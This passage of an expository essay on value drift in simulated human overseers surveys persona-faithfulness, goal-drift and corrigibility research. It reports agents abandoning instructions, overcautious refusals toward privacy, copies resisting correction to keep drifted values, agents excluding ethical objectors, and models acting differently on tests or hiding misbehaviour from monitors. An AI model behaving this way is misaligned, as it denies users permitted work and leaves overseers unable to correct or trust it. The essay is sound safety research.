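which settles at 0.99*f* / (0.01 + 0.99*f*). With 10% of the examples from Hugh, the weight levels off at 91%. With 1%, it levels off at 50%. A modest supply of fresh judgements would thus keep the error small, but only on questions that Hugh can judge for himself. On harder questions he has to read the models' answers first, and those may already contain the error.

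Iterated amplification assumes that errors do not keep accumulating over the rounds, an assumption that *AI Alignment* (2023), a survey of the field, calls crucial. *Paul's research agenda FAQ* raises the same worry, objecting that imitation loses many small details, so the new agent might be "mostly aligned" but wrong in many subtle ways. That may be tolerable after one round, but much less so after a hundred. Zhu agrees, but replies that imitation was never meant to guarantee alignment, which depends mostly on the further training, with its questions and audits.

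This reply needs overseers who can understand how the agent thinks. Zhu says that producing comprehensible descriptions of arbitrary thinking is a major open problem, and that Christiano was working on this more than on any other part of the agenda. The agent's explanations must also be honest, and Zhu admits that nothing guarantees this. He argues that honesty is probably the easiest way to earn a high reward, comparing the agent to a company whose numbers don't add up when it lies about its spending. But companies cheat less when audits are thorough and frequent and the penalties are heavy, so the overseers would have to be strict in all three respects.

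Fear of an audit deters an agent that knows its overseers would reject what it is doing, but an agent that has drifted may have nothing to hide. It can honestly explain that it gave privacy little weight, and the auditors will see a problem only if they give privacy more. According to Zhu, the operator's existing assistants do most of the inspection, and he trusts their judgement because he believes they are aligned. If they have drifted in the same direction as the new agent, they will approve of it. The further training is then another kind of copying, in which each generation passes on its standards rather than its answers.

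Copying might preserve a person's standards better than their answers. Zhu thinks that getting small details wrong matters little as long as the agent avoids major catastrophes, which are obvious enough that anyone would disapprove of them. When his imagined questioner objects that many subtle mistakes could add up to a catastrophe, Zhu replies that humans could make such mistakes too. This is a fair comparison with unaided humans, but his position gives up on preserving Hugh's values in detail and relies on preserving corrigibility and a few very robust values.

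Hubinger describes a version of imitative amplification with a similar check. Whenever the target model changes, M is inspected by Amp(M), which is a human assisted by M. If a real human takes part, every round includes someone who hasn't drifted, though that person still has to rely on M's help to inspect M.

The model might also learn to imitate the wrong thing. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) considers a model that tries to predict the outcome of the whole amplification process. If it predicts correctly, this should be no worse than running the process. This no longer holds if the model predicts anything else, such as a hostile future AI that pretends to be part of the process. Early predictions of the outcome could also change it, as in a self-fulfilling prophecy.

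### How closely a model can answer as one person

The errors of a hundred rounds begin with the error in the first, so it matters how well current models can answer as a particular person. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (Wang, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that Park and colleagues built in 2024 from interviews with 1,052 people. Agents given both the interviews and survey answers predicted people's replies to the General Social Survey, a long-running American opinion survey, 86% as well as the people reproduced their own replies later. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) gives more of the results: 83% with the interview alone, 74% for agents given only demographic details, and 66% on economic games, where people make decisions about money.

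A larger data set, Twin-2K-500, contains more than 500 answers from each of 2,058 Americans. Its basic simulated people, or *digital twins*, reach an average accuracy of 71.7%. The real people matched their own earlier answers about 82% of the time, so the twins reach about 87.7% of the human benchmark.

Such numbers look better than they are, because people are similar enough that a model can score well by describing a typical person. In *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025), twins with a rich personal record scored 0.748 on a measure that gives credit for near misses. Twins with only demographic details scored 0.746, and the difference was not statistically significant. Random answers scored 0.629. The average correlation between the twins' answers and the real people's was 0.197, so the twins captured roughly 4% of the variation between people. The rich record improved this correlation,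 but the twins still differed from each other less than real people do.

Wang and colleagues explain how a simulation can get the average right without providing any information about individuals. If someone randomly assigned a set of realistic answers to the simulated people, every average would stay the same, but we could learn nothing about a person from the answer they were assigned. In their reconstructions of 12 behavioural studies, the twins could reproduce average effects while giving little information about who differed from the average. Newer models and richer records helped on some measures but not reliably.

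People with extreme personality traits are the hardest to reproduce. In *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026) gave four models a person's Facebook posts and had them fill in a 60-item personality questionnaire as that person. The models did better for people who scored near the middle of each trait. For people with very high or very low scores, the models often stayed close to the centre, or did well at one end and badly at the other. Giving them more posts did not consistently reduce the error. The models included GPT-4 and Llama 3.1, which are now old, and Facebook posts may reveal little about personality.

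This is a problem for oversight because designers would choose Hugh for being unusually careful or fair, and a model that makes him more like the average person would lose those qualities. The model's answers to everyday questions could still look right.

### Personas that are wrong before they drift

In *The Failure Happens Before the Drift*, Atif, Saha and Choudhury (2026) tested whether language models can take on a person's values and keep them through repeated arguments. They selected about 1,200 people from the World Values Survey, an international survey of beliefs and attitudes, and used ten of each person's answers to place them at one of three levels on each of two scales. The first scale runs from traditional values, such as religion and authority, to secular-rational values, such as science and individual choice. The second runs from survival values, such as economic and physical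 security, to self-expression values, such as tolerance and trust. Each persona's prompt included these values, a short biography and a randomly assigned communication style.

GPT-4o, Gemini-2.5-Flash and the small open model Gemma-4-E4B played these people in about 4,000 discussions of topics such as water limits for farmers and the retirement age. The researchers paired personas from different cultures, and each persona had about six discussions. After each discussion, a model summarised what had happened and how it might have affected the persona's values. Later prompts included these summaries so changes in values could build up.

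A separate model, Gemini-3-Flash, then rated the values each persona had expressed on five-point scales. A persona counted as faithful if its first two conversations matched the values in its prompt, and as drifting if its conversations as a whole were judged differently from the first two. On the strict count, a persona with traditional values had to be rated as at least leaning traditional. The lenient count also accepted "balanced".

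| Model | Faithful at the start, strict (lenient) | Drifted later, strict (lenient) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 44.2% (52.5%) | 1.9% (0.8%) |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 44.6% (47.5%) | 3.9% (1.0%) |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 32.1% (37.1%) | 6.4% (2.4%) |

On the strict count, about 56% of GPT-4o personas were unfaithful from the start, nearly thirty times as many as drifted afterwards. A developer who checked only for change would have found the GPT-4o personas very stable, even though most never clearly expressed the values in their prompts.

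The errors also skewed toward a combination of traditional and survival values. The prompts gave this combination to 10.3% of the personas, but by the end 18.4% of GPT-4o's personas expressed it, as did 37.2% of Gemini's and 39.2% of Gemma's. The share of personas with moderate values on both scales fell from 19.8% to 13.0%, 7.7% and 6.6% respectively. Since so few personas drifted, most of this shift must have been present in the first two conversations.

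A persuasive communication style was the best predictor of unfaithfulness. It multiplied the odds of it by about three for Gemini and Gemma and by five for GPT-4o. Atif and colleagues suspect that telling a model to be persuasive makes it fall back on generic arguments from its training. If so, asking a simulated Hugh to argue for his verdict could make the verdict less like Hugh's.

Surprisingly, the biographies seem to have reduced faithfulness. When the researchers removed all demographic details and left only the values, strict faithfulness rose to 71% for GPT-4o and 68% for Gemini, but only to 39% for Gemma. Some of the gain may come from a different mix of personas, since this test used 82 chosen to cover all combinations of values evenly. Drift rose slightly, to 3.7% for GPT-4o, but that is only three of the 82 personas.

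Drift may not have been so rare. The personas were told in their prompt that values are deeply ingrained and take time and repeated engagement to change, which is close to an instruction not to drift. The judge also rated the first two conversations and the whole history in a single reply, which may have encouraged consistent ratings. And the whole history includes the first two conversations, which make up about a third of it for an average persona.

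The judge's ratings are uncertain too. Two people rated a sample of 40 conversations, and their agreement with the judge, Gemini-3-Flash, was 0.41 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance (0.67 for one person and 0.35 for the other). Atif and colleagues therefore treat their percentages as approximate and base their conclusion on the contrast between early failure and later stability, which all three models showed. They also note that they tested only three models, in English, on set topics and in artificial conversations.

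### Agents that abandon an instruction

The personas only had to talk, but an overseer has to do a job. Researchers have studied something closer to this by giving a language-model agent a goal and then tempting it away. *Technical Report* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues, 2025) defines *goal drift* as an agent's tendency to deviate from its original objective over time. In its experiments, agents managed a simulated stock portfolio with the goal of either maximising profit or minimising carbon emissions, while news and emails favoured the other goal. The drift score compares an agent's purchases under this pressure with those it makes without it. If the agent normally puts 80% of its budget into stocks that suit its goal, but only 60% under pressure, the score is 0.2.

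All four models drifted. When the prompt simply stated that the goal was profit, the scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93. A prompt stressing that this was the agent's only goal nearly eliminated the drift. The drift returned in a harder test, in which the agents first pursued profit for a while as a means of reducing emissions later. Claude 3.5 Sonnet almost always switched back to emissions on time. The other models drifted more after longer profit phases. Their drift came more from failing to sell stocks they already held than from buying the wrong ones. This resembles the YouTube example, except that here a single agent loses track of why it was pursuing the subgoal.

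Arike and colleagues looked for the cause of drift by changing the text in the agents' context. Filling the same length of text with one repeated word caused little drift, so distance from the original instruction is probably not the main cause. Replacing the agent's own earlier replies with nonsense caused much more drift, which suggests that agents continue whatever pattern they find in their history. Most of the correlations behind this explanation were not statistically significant, and the researchers call the evidence only suggestive.

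In March 2026, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues tested goal drift in more realistic software work in *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*. They set utility against privacy, convenience against security, and efficiency against security. For each pair they ran four experiments, varying which value the agent's instructions favoured and whether comments in the code argued for the other one. In each run the agent completed 12 programming tasks in random order, and the researchers used a simple text search of its code to check whether it had broken its instructions. They ran each experiment ten times per model, using GPT-5 mini, Haiku 4.5 and Grok Code Fast 1.

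The models drifted mostly towards privacy and security. GPT-5 mini never broke an instruction to keep user records identifiable when the code had no comments opposing it, but almost always broke it when such comments were present. Haiku 4.5 also drifted strongly towards privacy. When the instructions put efficiency ahead of security, GPT-5 mini followed them at first but was breaking them in every run by the ninth task. The other two models rarely broke them. Comments against privacy or security generally had much less effect. The exception was Grok Code Fast 1, which abandoned an instruction to protect privacy and told the user that it was exporting records without anonymising them.

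Some violations may have been mistakes. In the convenience experiments, GPT-5 mini and Grok broke the instructions more and more often even without pressure, but a second check with a language model found no sign that they intended to. Saebo and colleagues also note that they tested only values related to safety, that the programs were small, and that the instructions were somewhat contrived to force a choice between two options.

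### Taking over another agent's drift

Newer agents are less likely to drift under direct pressure, but they can adopt drift from another agent's record. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the stock-trading test with more recent models. Over 30 steps under pressure, every model except the older GPT-4o-mini showed essentially no drift. The other models then took over from the record of GPT-4o-mini after it had drifted for 30 steps. Qwen3-235B and Gemini-2.5-Flash, which had resisted the same pressure on their own, adopted the drift and generally made it worse.

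Models that reason at length before acting did better, but the reasoning versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini-2.5-Flash usually identified the right goal and did not fully pursue it. In the longest test with a temporary goal, most models put new money into the right stocks but kept the wrong ones they had inherited. Only GPT-5.1 consistently recovered across the stock-trading tests.

The effect was much weaker in a simulated emergency room, where agents sorted a queue of patients. Only Qwen3-235B still showed notable drift after taking over from a drifted agent under pressure. Menon and colleagues suggest that sorting a queue is less ambiguous than managing a portfolio, but did not test this explanation.

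This result is relevant to *strong HCH*. If developers used Ought's workaround with language models, they would give each new message to a fresh worker along with the written record. Every worker would start by reading what the last one did, so even a fresh model with the right instructions could continue the work of a predecessor that had drifted. In *weak HCH*, a copy sees only a question and a few answers, so it has less of a pattern to continue.

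### From prompted characters to a trained overseer

All these personas and agents got their values or goals from a prompt. H′ would learn from thousands of Hugh's decisions, which would probably produce a closer imitation than a biography and two lines about his values. The imitation might also be more stable, since Saebo and colleagues found that models mostly gave up instructions in favour of values they already had. But stability would help only if H′ imitated Hugh accurately after training, and a better prompt might not fix any errors. Arike and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to goals a model acquires in training, so the evidence here is indirect.

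The experiments were also short and simple compared with oversight. Results from six conversations or 12 programming tasks might apply to a copy that answers one question, but they are little evidence about one that works for months. The agents chose between two options, and the instructions usually made the correct choice clear. An overseer has to make finer judgements, such as how large a privacy loss a safer transit system would justify, and it may face an AI that searches for arguments that work on it. Low drift rates in these tests are therefore weak evidence that an overseer would keep its values. None of the experiments trained a second model on the first one's answers, so they don't show how fast errors grow over rounds of distillation.

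Models seem likely to fall back on defaults here too when they have little idea of what a person is like, because they do so in such different settings. The personas of Atif and colleagues moved towards survival values, the personality twins towards the middle of the scale, and most of the coding agents towards privacy and security. Because the defaults differ, developers would have to find out which way their own model leans. Voting among copies of the same model would not help, since they would all lean the same way.

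Some of these leanings would be hard to recognise as errors. Suppose Hugh would accept a small loss of privacy to prevent serious accidents, but the model simulating him refuses. The refusal looks responsible, so a reviewer who sees only that answer might well think it was Hugh's.

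## How drift can be detected and measured

No established measure of value drift exists for simulated overseers. Researchers have measured related effects in language models, such as how a long working session changes a model's answers and how far a planted opinion spreads through a group of agents. A test for overseers could combine parts of these methods.

### Building a test

Testing for drift requires a fixed set of questions about values. *ValueFlow* (Liu, Liu and Shen, 2026) uses ten yes-or-no questions for each of 56 values from the Schwartz Value Survey, a psychological questionnaire. For some questions, "yes" means rejecting the value, so a model can't get the highest score by agreeing with everything. When people checked a sample of the questions, they interpreted "yes" as intended about 87% of the time, so some questions probably measure something other than what was intended.

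Testers would learn more about a simulated overseer by asking it about trade-offs. They could ask whether it would accept a transit plan that exposes a given number of people's travel records for each life it saves, and raise the number until it refuses. That limit could change long before the overseer stopped saying that privacy matters.

Wording can have a larger effect than drift. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026), which tested nine frontier models, reports that rewording alone shifted a model's rate of reaching a verdict by up to 99 percentage points. Every group of copies should therefore get the same mix of wordings.

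Fresh copies provide the baseline. Hugh should answer the questions too, because a persona can misrepresent him from the start. With exact emulations, testers have to vary the wording or the starting state to learn how firmly a copy holds a view. Language models' answers vary even without these changes because the models usually choose words partly at random.

Testers then ask copies at known depths in a working tree the same questions. In *weak HCH*, a copy eight handovers down differs from a fresh one only in the messages it has read, so comparing their answers measures the effect of those messages.

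*ContextEcho* (Ding, Yu et al., 2026) used a similar method on long coding sessions. It took snapshots at 12 points in a 9,643-step session and asked the model 25 questions at each. For comparison, it asked the same questions after meaningless filler of the same length. In one case, a model said it had no preferences after the filler, but named Python as its favourite programming language after the real session. Unrelated sessions changed the answers about as much, so the cause was real work in general rather than the history of one session. These questions measured a model's manner of answering more than its values, but a test of overseers would need the same control.

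Testers also have to distinguish changed values from changed beliefs. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, asked models the same questions before and after they debated, read or did research. GPT-5 changed 54.7% of its stated positions after ten rounds of debate about moral dilemmas and safety. The experiment doesn't show how many of these changes came from new information and how many from new priorities. Testers could find out by telling both fresh and deep copies to assume the same facts. They could also give fresh copies the facts that the deep copies learned, without the arguments, and see whether their answers move in the same direction.

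| Comparison | What a difference would suggest |
|---|---|
| Hugh and fresh copies | The copies misrepresent him from the start |
| Fresh copies before and after unrelated work | Work of any kind changes their answers |
| Copies at depth 8 and fresh copies after unrelated work | The messages in the tree changed their beliefs or values |
| The same two groups, told to assume the same facts | The messages changed their values |

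### An example with 400 runs

Suppose fresh copies accept the principle "Never expose personal records without consent" in 90% of 400 runs, and copies at depth 8 accept it in 84% of 400 runs (invented figures). Two samples will differ a little by chance. The typical size of such a chance difference, the standard error, is

√(0.90 × 0.10 / 400 + 0.84 × 0.16 / 400) = 0.024,

or 2.4 percentage points. The observed difference of six points is therefore 2.5 standard errors. If depth had no effect, a difference at least this large would occur only about 1% of the time. For a single question that the testers chose in advance, this is good evidence of a change.

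A difference of 2.5 standard errors on one question is much weaker evidence of drift if that question stood out among twenty. The usual threshold of about 2.0 standard errors gives a false alarm 5% of the time, so twenty independent questions would produce at least one false alarm 64% of the time (1 − 0.95²⁰). The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of questions. This lowers the false alarm rate to 0.25% per question and raises the threshold to about 3.0 standard errors, so 2.5 isn't enough.

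This doesn't show that the copies are unchanged. The testers can ask the same question again in new runs, and because they have now chosen it in advance, the ordinary threshold applies. Alternatively, they can start with about 940 runs in each group, which would give them an 80% chance of detecting a true six-point difference at the stricter threshold. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) used the same correction with only 200 conversations per condition, but some of the effects it found were large. One kind of reminder slowed the decline in persona scores by 87%.

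The calculation also assumes that the runs are independent. Suppose the 400 deep copies came from 40 trees, ten from each. One persuasive message near the top of a tree could have changed all ten. If answers from the same tree have a correlation of 0.2, the 400 runs contain as much information as 143 independent ones, and the difference falls to 1.8 standard errors.

The control for beliefs needs large samples too. Suppose the testers tell both groups to assume the same facts, and acceptance is now 90% among fresh copies and 89% among deep ones. The gap has shrunk by five points, but the standard error of that change is 3.2 points. The change could easily be chance, so it doesn't show that changed beliefs explained most of the gap.

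Before they trust a result of "no drift", testers should check that they would notice drift if it were there. They could deliberately change the values of a few copies near the top and see whether the test detects the effect at depth 8. Liu and colleagues planted changes in this way. They varied the values that an agent saw in other agents' answers, and fitted a straight line to its own:

value expressed = *β* × average value seen + constant.

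With *β* = 0.98, an agent passes on almost all of a change, and with *β* = 0.28 it passes on about a quarter. After changes were planted in the first layer of a layered group of agents, a value with *β* = 0.98 stayed far from its baseline for many layers, while one with *β* = 0.28 soon returned to it. If every layer followed the formula exactly, 85% of a change would remain after eight layers with *β* = 0.98, and almost none with *β* = 0.28. A test that checked only values with a low *β* could therefore miss a serious problem. This method measures how planted changes spread, but not how often changes arise on their own.

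### What transcripts add to final answers

A tree can give the right final answer even though its copies have drifted. One branch might give privacy too little weight while another exaggerates the risk to it, and the errors might cancel, so that the copy at the top reaches the verdict Hugh would have reached. On the next question, the two errors might push the verdict in the same direction. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) argues more generally that a misaligned system may do no harm and an aligned one may do harm by accident, so outcomes alone can't establish misalignment.

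A whole transcript shows which aim each copy was working towards and where that aim changed. In the YouTube example, the final report includes only the 200% rise in views, but someone who reads from the top sees that copy A asked for more views without giving a reason.

Transcripts can also show that someone objected. In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had groups of language-model agents write business proposals. Some agents raised ethical concerns by email. Other agents ignored the objectors and then left them off later emails. A reader of the final proposal could not tell that the group had discussed the problem.

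Nobody can read the transcripts of a billion copies, but a sample can reveal common faults. If one line of delegation in 100 has lost its purpose, a random sample of 300 lines will include at least one such case 95% of the time. A sample of this size would almost certainly miss a fault that affects one line in a million. For faults that rare, it is better to start from the final answer and trace back the messages that influenced it most.

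Slow drift is hard to spot even in a complete transcript, because each message follows sensibly from the one before. It may help to show a reader only the first and last messages in a sequence and ask whether the last still serves the purpose of the first. A transcript also contains only what the copies wrote down. If a copy came to care less about privacy and never said so, the only sign might be that it didn't ask a question about privacy when it otherwise would have.

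### Do good parts make a good whole?

The value questions test copies one at a time, but a tree of copies that all pass can still pursue the wrong aim. *Superalignment with Dynamic Human Values* (Mai, Kaczér and colleagues, 2025) proposes to study this gap. In its scheme, a very capable model splits a task into parts that a human-level AI can solve and judge, then combines the solutions. People would regularly update the human-level AI so that it keeps up with changes in their values. The scheme depends on *part-to-complete generalisation*, the hypothesis that if the solutions to the parts are aligned, the complete solution will be too.

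Their example is a program that books a restaurant for a group. One part asks a guest which restaurants they like, another finds a restaurant that everyone likes, and a third books a table. Each part is fine by itself. But if the program books every restaurant any guest likes before looking for one they all like, five guests who each name three different places will end up with 15 bookings.

Mai and colleagues suggest measuring the problem by *sandwiching*. Researchers choose tasks that experts can judge but non-experts can't. A non-expert gives feedback on the parts, the system trains on that feedback, and experts then judge the complete solutions. If the experts reject many solutions whose parts all passed, the hypothesis fails for that kind of task. The paper reports no measurements. The proposal also depends on the human-level AI judging consistently from one part to the next, which value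 drift would undermine.

It is unclear whether anyone has run this test since, but Shen and colleagues ran a related one. They compared single agents with groups of agents built from the same model. Both were given 12 tasks in which business goals conflicted with ethics. With Claude Opus 4.1, the groups met the business goals better but behaved less ethically. On the ten consulting tasks, the groups' ethics scores were 0.48 lower on a scale from 0 to 1. Human raters judged 74 of the proposals and also found the groups' proposals less ethical. In the transcripts, agents with narrow tasks often seemed to drop ethical constraints that were not in their instructions.

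The researchers conclude that alignment "does not compose by default". But with the newer Claude Opus 4.5, the gap nearly disappeared on the consulting tasks and a hospital task, and stayed the same on a news-recommendation task. The GPT models showed no consistent gap. The experiment is good evidence that a group can be worse than its members, but it doesn't show how often this happens. It also didn't have anyone approve each part before judging the whole, so it leaves the hypothesis of Mai and colleagues largely untested.

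### Tests for unstable preferences

Older research has studied whether a model's preferences are likely to change if it examines them. In *Evaluating Stability of Unreflective Alignment*, Lucassen, Henry and colleagues (2024) looked for cycles, in which a model prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. Someone could exploit such a model by repeatedly charging it a small fee to swap one option for another it prefers. The researchers had GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 choose between pairs of cards from the game Dominion, then asked the models whether they wanted to remove any cycles in their choices.

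GPT-4 had fewer cycles in its preferences than GPT-3.5-turbo and, unlike that model, always chose to remove them under all six versions of the prompt. Lucassen and colleagues offer two interpretations of the lower number of cycles. More capable models may be approaching a stable set of preferences that still lets people correct them, or they may be moving towards resisting correction because greater ability leaves less room for inconsistency. GPT-4's readiness to remove cycles worried them because a model might also drop its aligned preferences if those turned out to be unstable.

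Both models are now old, and preferences about playing cards are very different from moral values. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* later tested nine newer models in situations closer to real use. None met all four of its conditions for coherent judgement, which include stable verdicts, in all three simulated deployments. Changing a verdict when the wording changes is a different kind of instability from revising a preference on reflection.

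Cycles in a simulated overseer's preferences could be an early warning of drift. A copy with the cycle above can remove it by reversing any one of its three preferences, and each reversal produces a different ranking. Two copies that start with identical preferences could therefore both become consistent but disagree about which option is best.

### How a test can miss drift

Asking a simulated human about privacy may make it think about privacy, which would change its later work. Ding and colleagues avoid this problem by questioning a duplicate and then discarding it, while the original session continues. Testers could do the same with any simulated human. But the duplicate's answer shows only what the simulated human thinks once asked about privacy, which it might never have considered while judging transit plans.

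Copies may also answer test questions differently from questions in their ordinary work, even without meaning to deceive. When Geng and colleagues compared what models said with what they did, Claude 4 Sonnet changed 24.9% of its stated positions after a debate but 40.0% of its actions. For GPT-5, the stated positions changed more than the actions. Großmann also cites an experiment in which models trained on descriptions of safety tests refused harmful requests more often on such tests. Testers could take cases that Hugh has already judged and hide them in a copy's ordinary work. But the copy is as clever as Hugh, and if he helped design the test, it may remember how the test works.

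The judges may also be unreliable, since judges from the same tree may have drifted in the same direction as the copies. Testers can check for this by having the judges rescore an old set of answers. Because the answers are the same, different scores would show that the judges have changed. Judges from outside the tree can still disagree with each other. When Ding and colleagues compared judges from five model families, the judges disagreed even about whether the average change was towards or away from the original manner of answering.

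After developers correct the drift that a test detects, drift that the test misses can remain. Suppose 100 of 1,000 copies have drifted and the test detects 80 of them. If the developers replace those 80 with sound copies, the share of drifted copies falls from 10% to 2%, but the test no longer detects any drift even though 20 drifted copies remain.

Training can make this worse. If developers adjust a model until it passes, it may learn to give the right answers on the test without changing how it judges real cases. Großmann cites evidence that training a model against a monitor that reads its reasoning can encourage it to hide misbehaviour. Developers can guard against this by keeping some questions secret and never using them to decide on a repair. Once they act on the results, those questions are no longer an independent check, and Hugh has to write and answer new ones.

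## Whether drift corrects itself, and what it does to the safety of the system

Tests catch only the drift that somebody thought to look for, so other drift could build up over many rounds unless the overseers repair it themselves. Christiano (2017), in *Corrigibility*, argues that they might. He uses the term broadly, for a system that helps people find out whether they built the right AI and correct their mistakes, keeps them informed and in control, and makes sure that later systems do the same.

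Most agents that inherit a distorted version of someone's preferences will pass the distortion on, because they prefer to build successors that share their own preferences. A corrigible agent prefers successors that share the overseer's preferences. Even if it knows these only roughly, it knows that the overseer would want that knowledge improved. A range of starting points therefore leads towards the same end state, which makes corrigibility a *basin of attraction*. Christiano argues that such systems tend to correct small errors, whereas many people imagine that a small error would make them fail.

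For a line of simulated overseers, the argument has four premises:

1. The first copy is nearly corrigible.
2. A nearly corrigible copy wants its faults repaired.
3. It can notice them.
4. Repair removes error faster than new error arises.

### Starting close enough

Christiano thinks the starting point is easy to reach. One doesn't need to know much about a person to predict that she wants her robot to turn off when she presses the off button, or that she doesn't want it to lie to her. He also expects it to be easier to judge whether a plan misleads someone than to invent a clever deception.

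Wei Dai worries that people can't spell out how to help someone without taking control. If so, copies that see only fragments of a situation may fail to pass this skill on. In *The limits of corrigibility*, Armstrong (2018) argues that strong corrigibility requires working out what people value, except in a few simple examples. If he is right, corrigibility, which was supposed to be an easy starting point, is about as hard to reach as the goal it was meant to replace. In a comment under Armstrong's post, Christiano agreed that nobody had defined the concept precisely and that there was no training method he believed would ensure it.

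The meaning of "nearly" is also unclear. Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of brain-like AI, imagines an agent that always does what its supervisor wants, except that it won't let the frogs of the Amazon go extinct. It looks more than 99.9% corrigible, because the exception will almost never matter. But it would work against any attempt to remove the exception, so by the standard the argument needs, it may not be corrigible at all. Byrnes accepts that under *some* definition, a 95% corrigible agent would help people make it fully corrigible, and he thinks finding that definition would be very useful.

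### Wanting to be repaired

*Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) points out that a partly learned goal often gives an AI a reason to avoid further changes to that goal, including corrections, because most goals are easier to achieve if the AI keeps pursuing them. Christiano's agent is an exception because it acts on the overseer's present wishes, which include being able to correct it. For example, it turns off when the overseer presses the off button because the overseer wants it to.

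A faithful copy of Hugh shares his long-term values, so it may accept correction only because correction serves those values. Christiano warns that this kind of corrigibility is fragile, because even a slight difference in values would make the agent and the overseer adversaries. If a copy came to care much more about animals than Hugh does, it could foresee that Hugh would undo the change, which would be a loss by its new values. The basin argument therefore fits emulations less well than the assistants Christiano made it for.

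A copy of Hugh whose values had drifted might still want to hear about it and accept correction if Hugh is wary of his own mistakes. *Paul's research agenda FAQ* describes people who know that they have biases and blind spots and look for ways to remove them. Zhu thinks this caution strengthens itself, because someone who worries about going wrong wants to get better at spotting how. That is a good reason to choose such a person, though nobody knows whether the trait would survive a change in his other values.

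Developers may be able to build something similar into a trained model. Hudson proposes a method that turns nearly any goal into a corrigible version. The AI predicts how much reward it would get if it could prevent updates without losing any reward by doing so. Designers then use that prediction to set its reward when it accepts the updates, so it gains nothing by resisting. The method might help with a model like H′, but an emulation has no reward for designers to adjust.

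Byrnes tells a story in which an agent that wants to be corrigible stops being so. The agent studies its supervisor's psychology so that it can better do what she wants, and realises how deeply she cares about her best friend. Then it reads a book which argues that when she imagines her friend's feelings, a little shadow of the friend exists in her brain. Because the agent tends to adopt her attitudes, it starts to care about the friend too. One day it imagines that she might try to hurt the friend, and it resolves to help her with everything except that. The supervisor can no longer correct the agent on this matter, though the exception seems harmless because the case will probably never come up.

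Byrnes admits that he made the story up and that it treats an AI like a person. He tells it because he thinks the case for the basin rests on a similar story. The comparison with people makes the story more applicable to copies of Hugh, who would form attachments and make private resolutions just as he does.

Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, replied that this sort of drift threatens every goal, so it gives no special reason to doubt corrigibility. For example, an AI trained to make money might alter itself to enjoy its work, and end up working even when it makes no money. He expects agents to get better at keeping their goals stable as they become more intelligent. Byrnes is less worried about whether they eventually learn this than about whether an AI might be able to do serious damage first.

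### Noticing the faults

Gillen (2025), in *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss*, expects engineers to run out of visible faults. He compares them to shipbuilders who can test a ship only on a lake but must promise a customer that it will survive an ocean storm after ten years of wear. Leaks show up on the lake and are easy to fix. The builders can't test on the lake whether the ship will hold together in the storm, so they have to predict this from theory, and he thinks AI developers lack the theory to make such predictions.

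A corrigible AI would help less than one might hope because, Gillen thinks, it can only speculate about most of the important changes ahead, as the researchers do. He gives examples from human psychology. A person may keep up habits that please his parents and teachers until he examines them carefully and finds that he doesn't endorse them. Someone else may seek the approval of an imagined mentor, but only when he thinks the mentor knows more than he does, so the mentor becomes irrelevant as he learns more. Something similar could easily happen to a copy of Hugh. As it works out things Hugh never knew, it may see less and less reason to ask what he would think.

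One commenter asked Gillen why the AI couldn't start to run into a problem and report it while it still wants to. Gillen agreed that this could happen, but thought most such changes are too sudden, since people usually notice all at once that they don't endorse a habit. A reply pointed out that people often take a long time to change a habit, and that religious people often lose their faith in stages. Gillen accepted the comparison with lost faith, in which the AI's overseers are like a pastor who tries to catch the process in time and sometimes succeeds.

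Overseers made of short-lived copies have particular trouble noticing gradual changes in the messages around them, because a copy that starts fresh each morning doesn't remember the earlier messages. Byrnes suggests periodically letting a saved version of a mind inspect its later version and undo harmful changes, but the saved version would face the same difficulty as any fresh copy that reviews a long-running one.

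### Keeping up with new errors

Another commenter under Gillen's post argued that a more capable AI can do more of the repair itself, and that people and AI together only need to make progress on average. Gillen replied that some nearly aligned systems would correct themselves, but that they don't have the faults that worry him, which are those an AI is content to keep after thinking about them.

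They also disagreed about whether an AI that learns from correction will keep listening. Gillen expects it to stop after enough updates, once it is confident that it knows what people want. The commenter answered that a good reasoner never stops, because enough surprising evidence will always change its mind.

A small example with invented numbers supports both of them. Suppose a copy is 99.9% sure that it knows what Hugh wants, and that Hugh is 100 times as likely to object if it is wrong. After one objection, the probability that the copy is wrong rises from 0.1% to

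(0.001 × 100) / (0.001 × 100 + 0.999) = 9%.

It may well conclude that Hugh is confused and carry on. After a second independent objection, the probability is 91%. As the commenter says, the copy can still be corrected, but Hugh has to object twice, and the first mistake may already have caused harm.

Byrnes doubts more generally that drift corrects itself, because a mind can change in a huge number of ways as it learns. Some changes might weaken its wish to be corrigible or its ability to monitor itself, and others might alter its idea of what corrigibility is. If there were 2,000 independent kinds of change and each had a 99.9% chance of being caught and reversed, the chance of catching and reversing all of them would be only about 14%.

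Shah objects that these chances aren't independent, because an intelligent agent that wants to stay corrigible will avoid any change that it sees would end its corrigibility. Similarly, most ways of handling a glass would break it, but not every glass in Shah's house is broken. The analogy works for changes that the agent chooses and understands. The agent in the story about the friend chose its exception, but it didn't choose to start caring about the friend, which led to the exception.

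Vaniver, in the same exchange, separates two claims that people conflate: that a fully corrigible agent won't lose its corrigibility by accident, and that a partly corrigible agent will help people make it fully corrigible. He finds the second less plausible, because there may be many kinds of nearly corrigible agents that would never become fully corrigible. Christiano concedes a similar point. He is sure that some small changes to a mind would make it lose its corrigibility, and says designers have to build agents for which those changes are unlikely.

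### A model of the dispute

A simple formula makes the disagreement more exact. Let the deviation be the distance between an overseer's values and the original's, on a scale where an overseer at 1 no longer wants to be corrected. At each step,

next deviation = *a* × present deviation + bias + noise.

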